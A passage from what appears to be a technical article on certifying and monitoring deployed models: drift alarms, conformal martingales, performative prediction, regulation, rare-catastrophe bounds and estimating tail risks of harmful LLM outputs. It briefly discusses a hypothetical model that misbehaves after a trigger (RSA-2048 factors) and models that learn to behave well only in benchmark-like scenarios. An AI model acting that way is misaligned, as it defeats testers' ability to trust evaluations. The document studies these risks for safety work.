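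Suppose the running failure rate never exceeds the original rate by more than $\epsilon$. A false alarm can then occur only if $U$ is too low or some $L_t$ is too high. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, however long the monitoring lasts. This holds even if the deployment distribution drifts, provided the developer uses a confidence sequence that allows for drift.

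Take the hospital that found 80 errors in 1,000 scans and so had an upper bound of 9.6%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds once $L_t$ passes 14.6%. A crude confidence sequence applies Hoeffding's inequality at every step and spreads a 5% chance of error over all future steps:

$$L_t = \frac{\text{errors so far}}{t} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(\pi^2 t^2 / (6 \times 0.05)\big)}{2t}}.$$

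If the model's error rate is 25% from the first day of monitoring, the alarm comes after about 780 scans, about 195 of them misread. If the rate is 20%, the alarm comes after about 3,400 scans, about 680 of them misread. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter confidence sequences, which detect the same increase sooner, but small increases always take longer to confirm than large ones. For a similar monitor, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected delay that shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

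A running average also responds slowly if the error rate rises late. After 10,000 scans with an 8% error rate, a jump to 25% would take over 6,300 further scans to bring the average up to 14.6%. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise the alarm when any of them does. The developer can then no longer guarantee that there will probably never be a false alarm, but if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average wait for one is at least $1/\delta$ cases.

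The size of a visible change does not reliably predict its effect on the failure rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained networks on clean handwritten digits, then ran the monitor on distorted ones with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently trigger the alarm. Moving the digits within the picture did, although this would arguably bother a human reader least.

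### Betting against exchangeability

Another kind of monitor, the conformal test martingale, tests for any departure from exchangeability, whether or not the failure rate has risen. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a gambling game.

As in conformal prediction, each new case gets a score for how wrong the model's prediction was. The case's p-value is the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

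An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar. Before each case, the gambler can bet that the next p-value $p$ will be low or high, or sit out. A bet on a low value multiplies the gambler's money by $1.5 - p$, and a bet on a high value multiplies it by $0.5 + p$. Both factors average 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in $c$ chance of ever multiplying the starting money by $c$. A developer who raises the alarm when the gambler reaches 100 dollars therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

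If the model starts making unusually large errors, the p-values fall. When they are all about 0.1, each bet on a low value multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and the gambler has more than $100 after 14 cases.

The ordinary martingale can also raise an alarm when a change is for the better. In an experiment on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's 90% intervals then contained the true value more often than before, but the martingale still raised an alarm.

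The monitoring method WATCH uses two martingales, one of which is computed from the inputs alone. When that one grows large enough, the software starts estimating importance weights and uses them to calculate the p-values for the main martingale. Consider a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the new patients are somewhat younger, the weights account for the change and the main martingale stays low. If they are much older than anyone in the earlier data, no weights can account for the change, and both martingales rise. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the main martingale rises while the input martingale stays low, which suggests that the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

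Prinster and colleagues also compared how long their approach and Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods take to raise an alarm after a harmful change. The table gives the average delay, measured in cases.

| Data | Martingale, at most a 1% chance of any false alarm | Risk monitor, same limit | Martingale, on average 20,000 cases or more to a false alarm | Risk monitor, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
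| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The comparison used changes in the relation between inputs and labels, with the risk monitor's tolerance set to zero. Under the stricter limit, the martingale detected these changes over three times faster than the risk monitor. Under the looser limit, it was clearly faster only for superconductors.

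### Which alarm a certificate needs

WATCH treats a change as harmless if the weights can account for it, but such a change can still raise the failure rate. In the earlier example with groups A and B, a different mix of cases alone raised it from 2.9% to 10.5%. With correct weights, the p-values remain evenly spread and give no grounds for an alarm. WATCH's prediction sets would adapt to the new mix, which protects someone who uses them, but a developer who has promised a failure rate below 4% needs to monitor the failure rate itself.

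An alarm for any change is still useful as an early warning. If a hospital installs a new scanner, a martingale computed only from the inputs may detect the difference before anyone has labelled a new scan. The hospital can then label a few hundred scans to check whether the model still works. However, staff who investigate many harmless changes may start to ignore the alarm.

The absence of an alarm from either kind of monitor is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The documentation of MAPIE, a software library for conformal prediction, warns in *Exchangeability Testing* that no single test can detect every violation. For example, if the scores become more extreme in both directions, the p-values may cluster near 0 and near 1 while still averaging 0.5, and the gambler described above then gains nothing on average by betting on low or high values. MAPIE also advises against shuffling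 the records before a test, because shuffling makes them exchangeable and so hides any change over time.

Even a perfect test of past data couldn't detect a change that hasn't started. For example, Christiano's imagined model, which misbehaves once it sees the factors of RSA-2048, would have a normal-looking record until someone published those factors.

### Late labels and harm before the alarm

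Monitoring the failure rate requires labels, which can take a long time to arrive. A radiologist can check a scan the same day, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method keeps its guarantee against false alarms when labels arrive in delayed batches, but a failing model stays in use longer because of the delay.

Labels are also expensive, so a hospital might have radiologists check a random one in a hundred scans. The monitor still needs about 780 labelled scans to detect an error rate of 25%, by which time the model has read 78,000 scans and misread about 19,500. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't limit the number of misread scans, because it applies only when nothing harmful has happened.

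Some labels are never observed. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It therefore can't tell from its records whether the model wrongly rejects many reliable people. The bank could learn more by lending to a small random share of rejected applicants, though it would have to accept some losses.

### Models that change their own inputs

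A deployed model can also change the cases it later receives. Perdomo and colleagues named this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Traffic forecasts change which roads people take, and crime predictions change where police patrol, which may deter the predicted crime.

Write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases when model $\theta$ is in use. A later overview with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), calls $D$ the distribution map. If $L_\theta(Z)$ is 1 when model $\theta$ fails on case $Z$ and 0 otherwise, a developer who tests a new model on cases collected under the old one estimates

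$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\text{old})}[L_{\text{new}}(Z)], \quad\text{but deployment gives}\quad \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\text{new})}[L_{\text{new}}(Z)].$$

A random sample of today's cases is not necessarily exchangeable with the cases that follow the release. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of loan applicants who change their finances to suit a credit model. Suppose 100 applicants would default, and the model identifies 80 of them in a test. If half of those 80 then learn to look like good borrowers but would still default, the model misses 60 defaulters instead of 20, even though the test sample was fair when the bank drew it.

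The size of this effect depends on the application. In OpenAI's deployment simulations, misbehaviour rates changed by at most about 2.5-fold on newer conversations, including the effect of ordinary changes in what people asked. Chat users generally have less reason than loan applicants to adapt to a model's weaknesses, but people trying to get around its safeguards have good reason to.

A random audit after release draws from $D(\text{new})$, so its sample already includes the model's effects on its inputs. But the labels can still be misleading. If a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the illness never develops, the warning may count as a false alarm even though it helped. Developers often respond to such shifts in the distribution by retraining on the new data, which changes the distribution again.

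### The Epic sepsis model

Evaluations of one commercial sepsis model show how useful a local check can be. Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside evaluations of the first version found AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is no better than guessing, to 0.83.

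Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital system can fine-tune on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it prospectively on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The table gives results for each system at the alert threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

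| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

At every site, the new version beat the old one, whose AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This is consistent with the idea that training on similar data improves performance, but Epic also changed the type of model and its inputs, so fine-tuning may not explain all of the improvement. The sites still weren't interchangeable after fine-tuning. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and only a test on Michigan's own patients could show how many fewer.

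The last column of the table matters to anyone who wants to use these figures to certify the model. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

The sepsis labels may also depend on the alerts. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both could help create the sepsis label that makes the alert look correct. The rate of sepsis at each site stayed in line with earlier years after the new version went live, which suggests this effect was small. When the researchers counted only scores from before staff showed any sign of suspecting sepsis,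 the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them locally. The first version also stayed in use despite the evidence against it. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version.

### What regulators ask for

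Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act applies the same standard to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. All three must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must also take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. For systems developed without training on data, these rules cover only the test data.

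Statistically, the case for representative test data is much stronger than the case for representative training data, because a certificate's validity doesn't depend on where the training data came from. Article 10 also allows developers to meet the standard with a combination of datasets. Read literally, this might let a representative training set make up for an unrepresentative test set, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

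Article 15 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and requires providers to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. A hospital still has to find out which patients that accuracy was measured on.

Medical regulators distinguish the roles of the datasets more clearly than the AI Act does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) adopted a similar set in 2025. Both sets call for data that represent the intended patients, test data independent of the training data, and tests under clinically relevant conditions. They also ask manufacturers to monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining. The principle of independence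 addresses leakage, which can invalidate a certificate and which Article 10 of the AI Act doesn't mention. Unlike the Act, however, these principles are not legally binding.

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. According to Recital 155, this is also important for systems that keep learning after release. Article 72 does not specify how to choose cases, how many to label or how quickly to detect a decline in performance. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

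In July 2026, the European Union postponed Articles 10 and 15 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't name Article 72, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists it as applicable to many such products since 2 August 2026. But monitoring under Article 72 is meant to check continued compliance with requirements that include Articles 10 and 15, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have the same later dates. Until those dates, providers may have to monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

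## Average performance, retraining and rare catastrophes

A model can cause a catastrophe that testing didn't reveal, even if training, test and deployment cases all come from one distribution, the test cases are new to the model, and the graders never make a mistake. This is because a certificate bounds how often failures happen, and some failures are too harmful to allow even once.

### One catastrophe in 10N answers

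A reader named Daniel raised this problem in the comments on Christiano's 2020 proposal. Suppose a developer trains a model on $N$ human answers and then uses it for $10N$ more questions from the same pool. The model can't tell training from deployment, but it could give a catastrophic answer with probability $1/(10N)$ each time. The chance that it gets through $N$ checked answers without a catastrophe is

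$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10N}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90,$$

and the chance of at least one catastrophe in deployment is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10N}\right)^{10N} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63.$$

The chance that both happen is about 57%. This doesn't require any planning by the model, since an accidental error that occurred equally often would do as much damage.

The certificate is correct. By the rule of three, $N$ clean answers bound the failure rate at about $3/N$, which is thirty times the true rate. But at that upper bound, $10N$ answers could include thirty catastrophes. To be 95% confident that the next $M$ answers have at most a 1% chance of including a catastrophe, a tester needs about $300M$ clean tests, so the test has to be far larger than the deployment.

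Christiano accepted this limit, but replied that without the proposed scheme the developer would not get the right behaviour even on average, and that adversarial training wouldn't help because nobody could tell whether the behaviour it uncovered was good or bad. The scheme was meant to reduce the problem to one of robustness, which some extension of adversarial training might then solve. This seems a fair defence, but it leaves the robustness problem open.

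### When average performance is enough

In 2021, Christiano described decisions as low-stakes if no small number of them makes much difference, so the developer cares only about average performance over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A spam filter roughly fits this description. When spammers change their tactics, the filter does badly at first, then improves as the developer retrains it on the new messages. Because of this retraining, the developer doesn't have to assume that future messages will resemble current ones.

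The formal version uses regret, the total amount a system loses compared with a better one. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the model gives output $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as intended from then on. If the model outputs $y_t$ and an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend, would have output $y_t^*$, then

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big].$$

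Christiano's goal is to keep this within $O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$.

- $T$ is the number of decisions.
- $\rho$ is the most that any one decision can matter, meaning the largest possible difference between $U_t(y)$ and $U_t(y')$ for two outputs at the same step.
- $k$ is the delay before retraining takes effect. By the decision at time $t+k$, the developer has trained the model on everything up to time $t$, so $\rho k$ is roughly the most damage the system can do before a correction.
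- $\sqrt{T}$ means that total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.
- $O$ hides a constant factor that does not depend on $\rho$, $k$ or $T$.

Suppose the constant is 1, each decision can make a difference of at most one dollar, and retraining lags by 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the bound is $100,000, or ten cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is $1 million, or one cent per decision. But if one decision could make a difference of ten billion dollars, the bound over a million decisions would be a quadrillion dollars, which is too large to offer any protection.

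The $\sqrt{T}$ comes from a standard proof about gradient descent, the usual method for training a model. Let $\theta_t$ be the model's parameters at step $t$, $\ell_t$ the loss on that step's case and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss. After each case, the developer sets $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta g_t$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For any fixed comparison model $\theta^*$,

$$\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta^*\|^2 = \|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t \cdot (\theta_t - \theta^*) + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2.$$

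If the loss is convex, its graph is shaped like a bowl and lies above each of its tangents, so

$$\ell_t(\theta_t) - \ell_t(\theta^*) \le g_t \cdot (\theta_t - \theta^*).$$

Adding up all the steps cancels most of the distances and leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\ell_t(\theta_t) - \ell_t(\theta^*)\big] \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting model to $\theta^*$ and $G$ is the length of the longest gradient. With $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$, the right-hand side is $DG\sqrt{T}$.

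The proof holds wherever the cases come from, even if an adversary chooses each one after seeing the current model. The guarantee therefore requires neither training–test similarity nor test–deployment exchangeability. It does require a comparison model that performs well on the cases that arise, and the developer must keep retraining, because the guarantee does not cover a model that they stop updating at release.

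The proof also assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano acknowledged this gap but expected a similar bound to hold whenever gradient descent can easily find a good model, and he thought the experiments known at the time were broadly consistent with that. His expectation is reasonable, but the guarantee remains unproven for neural networks.

Even a proven bound would limit only the total number of mistakes, not when they occur. A model that has made 1,000 fewer mistakes than the bound allows could get its next 1,000 answers wrong without exceeding the bound.

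One commenter objected that the low-stakes setting leaves more of the generalisation problem unsolved than it appears to. The model can adapt gradually to new situations, but only if the training signal is already correct there. Suppose a hospital retrains its X-ray model every night on its radiologists' labels. If a new disease appears and the radiologists mistake it for pneumonia, the model learns the same mistake, and its regret as measured by their labels stays low.

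Christiano intended the low-stakes setting to isolate this difficulty of finding a good objective. He accepted that nobody can calculate the true utilities, because the best decision may depend on facts that emerge years later. A low-stakes setting can still be unsafe. Christiano argued that even if safeguards forced every big change to happen in thousands of small steps, the situation could still deteriorate gradually if people didn't understand what the AI was doing.

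### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

A low average error rate does not make a system safe when a single mistake can be catastrophic. A system that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions does very well by the standard of regret, but if each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one altogether is 0.004%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what it would take to learn under these conditions.

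In Plaut and colleagues' model, an AI agent receives an input $x_t$ at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability that action $y$ avoids catastrophe on input $x$, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps is the product of these values. Regret is now the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows.

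The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some reason to apply an answer to a new case. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action on input $x$, then for some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Copying what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current case.

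This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps has regret approaching 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even when the inputs are i.i.d. and the agent knows all of them in advance, so a perfect match between past and future cases does not prevent the catastrophe.

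The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions to the mentor, with $L = 1$. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there. A wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of getting through all million steps without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

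The positive result also requires the agent to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough for ordinary online learning. This limits how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. It asks the mentor questions at random times and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. Before it acts, it also checks whether it has seen the mentor take the same action on a sufficiently similar input, and asks the mentor if it hasn't.

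For inputs with $n$ dimensions, regret then shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With one dimension and a million steps, the agent would ask for help on about 10% of the steps. With ten dimensions, it would ask on about 72%, and halving its regret would take about two million times as many steps. These are upper bounds, so an agent might do better in practice, but they suggest that it would need a mentor's help often and for a long time.

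Similarity plays a different role here than in Shah's slogan. An ordinary certificate is valid whatever the training data. Here the mentor's earlier answers are the training data, and the guarantee against catastrophe depends on how well those answers apply to new cases. A dose that a doctor approved for a patient weighing 70 kilograms is probably safe for a similar patient weighing 71. But if the second patient is allergic to the drug, a small difference in the medical record makes a large difference to safety. $L$ must then be large, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to it.

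The guarantee also depends on the quality of the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), uses the same strategy of acting in familiar states and asking for help in unfamiliar ones. It notes that the objective can also represent the total amount of irreversible damage, which fits harms that build up gradually.

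### Testing for one failure in a billion flights

Engineers faced the problem of very rare failures long before language models. Aircraft control software may be required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check this by running the software. With one copy running, the mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, it would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten. One failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

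They then considered whether repairs could shorten the test. In a reliability growth model, engineers record how the failure rate falls as they fix each bug, then extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in that experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

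Retraining a model on its failures has the same limitation. Each correction leaves rarer failures, which take longer to find. Retraining is acceptable in a low-stakes setting, because rare failures do little harm on average, but it gives no assurance against a rare catastrophe.

A common way around the problem is to combine several imperfect safeguards. If a model fails on one case in 10,000 and a separate monitor also fails on one in 10,000, both will fail on one in 100 million, provided their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli also criticised this approach for separately written versions of the same program, and argued that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. A model and a monitor trained on similar data could easily miss the same cases.

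Testing is easier when a tester can run cases much faster than they arise in use. For a system that receives one input a day, with tests that take a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's wait falls to 1.3 years. Developers can likewise test many copies of a language model at once, but a deployed language model can receive far more inputs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. To be 95% confident that one day's messages have at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a tester would need about 750 billion tests without a catastrophe, or 300 days' worth of messages.

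Self-driving cars pose a similar problem. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, a new system would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to drive that far.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond what anyone can achieve, and even more often near or beyond what anyone can demonstrate. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later called the reliability levels that people can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical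 testing for its most demanding safety level, but also notes that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

These limits apply to testers who only count failures. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a tester with access to its internals can learn something even from answers that cause no harm.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer to a particular prompt in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding to its internal states a vector that makes harmful answers more likely. Then they sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This reweighting uses the same identity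 as for covariate shift, but here the tester can calculate the weights exactly, because the probability of each answer can be computed under both models.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in ten. A sample of 500 answers from the original has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. The same number from the unsafe version would contain about 50, and if each has a weight of about 1/1,000, the estimated rate for the original is one in 10,000. In experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

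They also showed that testing one answer per prompt can miss many harmful responses. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it complied at least once with 74%. Rewording one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28% for the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases. Precise estimates for a list of prompts are therefore a poor guide to deployment if users will phrase their requests differently.

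The method can underestimate the risk if the original model can fail in a way that the unsafe version rarely does. Liu and colleagues' method needs no separate unsafe model. It starts many answers with the original model and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies the partial answers that look most likely to turn harmful and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group of answers keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the answers, but a bad grouping makes it very noisy.

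Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model that, for one prompt, produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. With 14,336 samples per run, estimates from the two best versions of their method averaged within 5% of the rate from direct sampling. That comparison is imprecise because the estimates varied between runs by more than the probability itself, and the direct rate came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million. The best versions were about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but one that grouped answers only by how toxic they already looked was less efficient. On Llama-3.1-8B, the errors were 14–26% in three categories of harmful request, but those failures were not very rare, with probabilities of 0.25% or more.

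Because all the samples come from the original model, a tester can reuse them after changing the definition of a failure. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, two methods that sample from a modified distribution underestimated the new rate by about 60%, while the best versions of their method came within about 2% of it.

A different problem is to estimate how often random prompts trigger a failure when the model always gives its most likely answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested methods for doing this on transformers with one to four layers. The methods estimated how often each model would produce a particular next token, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Those that searched for prompts producing the token often found none and estimated zero. A method that recombined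 parts of the model's internal states overestimated the probability, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its estimates were sometimes far too low. The method assumes a shape for the distribution of internal states, and they traced some of its worst underestimates to tails that didn't match that shape. Which method was best depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. For a catastrophic failure, a developer might sensibly prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

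### Extrapolating to a larger deployment

To forecast what will happen with prompts that nobody has tested, a developer needs to know how quickly the risk rises among the most dangerous prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each test prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score,

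$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and assume that among the highest scores, the share $S(\psi)$ of prompts that score above $\psi$ satisfies

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

They fit this line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a line, because the tails of many distributions approach this form, called a Gumbel tail.

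For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the Gumbel assumption, it shrinks by another third each time the prompts become ten times rarer. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts should have a probability of at least 0.2%, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 at least 1.7%. A developer could forecast this without seeing any harmful answers, as long as they could calculate the probabilities directly.

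Jones and colleagues compared the Gumbel method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the test prompts, not only the riskiest. The table shows each method's average error as a multiple, converted from a logarithmic scale, for prompts that try to get a model to explain how to make dangerous substances.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 50-fold | 250-fold |
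| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 20-fold | 320-fold |

The choice of tail greatly affected the forecasts, although both methods used the same test prompts. The Gumbel method's forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but they can't be used to certify safety because they may be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

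Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for keywords, the average error in the highest probability was only about 1.5-fold.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so their method needs exchangeability as well as an assumption about the tail. They tested it only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect it to extend to billions of prompts, but the linear trend may not hold for a million-fold increase.

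Angell and colleagues used their own estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen prompts, and the forecasts were good. Their prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, randomly split into 30% for the test and 70% for deployment. Almost every request would therefore have had paraphrases in both sets, which makes this task much easier than forecasting the worst case among new kinds of request.

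Other methods make different assumptions about the tail. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts how many harmful requests will succeed if an attacker keeps trying, assuming that success rates per attempt follow a beta distribution across requests. Under that assumption, the share of requests that still fail after $N$ attempts eventually falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is one of the distribution's parameters. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut the share by about half. But if the model would never comply with a third of the requests, the share can't fall below a third, and a small test may not reveal that limit.

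Extrapolation would help little if Daniel's model gave a catastrophic answer with the same tiny probability on every prompt, because no prompt would be riskier than any other and there would be no trend to extend. A developer who knew what the catastrophic answer would look like might be able to read its probability directly from the model, but one who only sampled answers would probably not see it. Extrapolation works best when ordinary prompts already carry some of the same risk, so that the worst prompts in deployment are more extreme versions of those in the test.

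## Which safety arguments need which assumption

Forecasting a model's worst behaviour from a sample of prompts requires exchangeability and an assumption about the tail of the distribution. Other safety arguments (chains of premises and evidence meant to show that a system is safe enough to use) have different requirements, and some need no assumption about distributions at all. Developers seldom spell these requirements out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. (Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose.)

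### A low measured failure rate

The simplest safety argument is that a model rarely failed in a test, so it will rarely fail in use. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, based on simulated deployment, had this form.

This argument needs test–deployment exchangeability, a test that is new to the model, and graders who can recognise failures. It doesn't need training–test similarity. OpenAI's worst forecast, for calculator hacking, probably failed because the simulation and the product ran the model with different software, so test and deployment were not exchangeable.

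Companies report how their models do on alignment benchmarks, which are standard sets of scenarios that might provoke misbehaviour. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game these benchmarks. This could happen in two ways. If the developer trained the model on the benchmark's own scenarios, the test is not independent of training, and testing on fresh scenarios of the same kind would fix that. But if the model learned to behave well whenever a situation looks like a benchmark, fresh scenarios in the same style would give the same misleadingly good result. A run of 1,000 of them without a failure would put a valid upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate in benchmark-like scenarios, but no bound on the failure rate in real use.

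### Inability to cause the harm

A developer can also argue that a model can't cause a particular harm, whatever its aims. Causing the harm would take a certain ability, such as running a long cyberattack without help. Skilled testers tried hard to get the model to show this ability and failed. If nobody in deployment can get more out of the model than the testers did, and the model can't do better on its own initiative, then it can't cause the harm.

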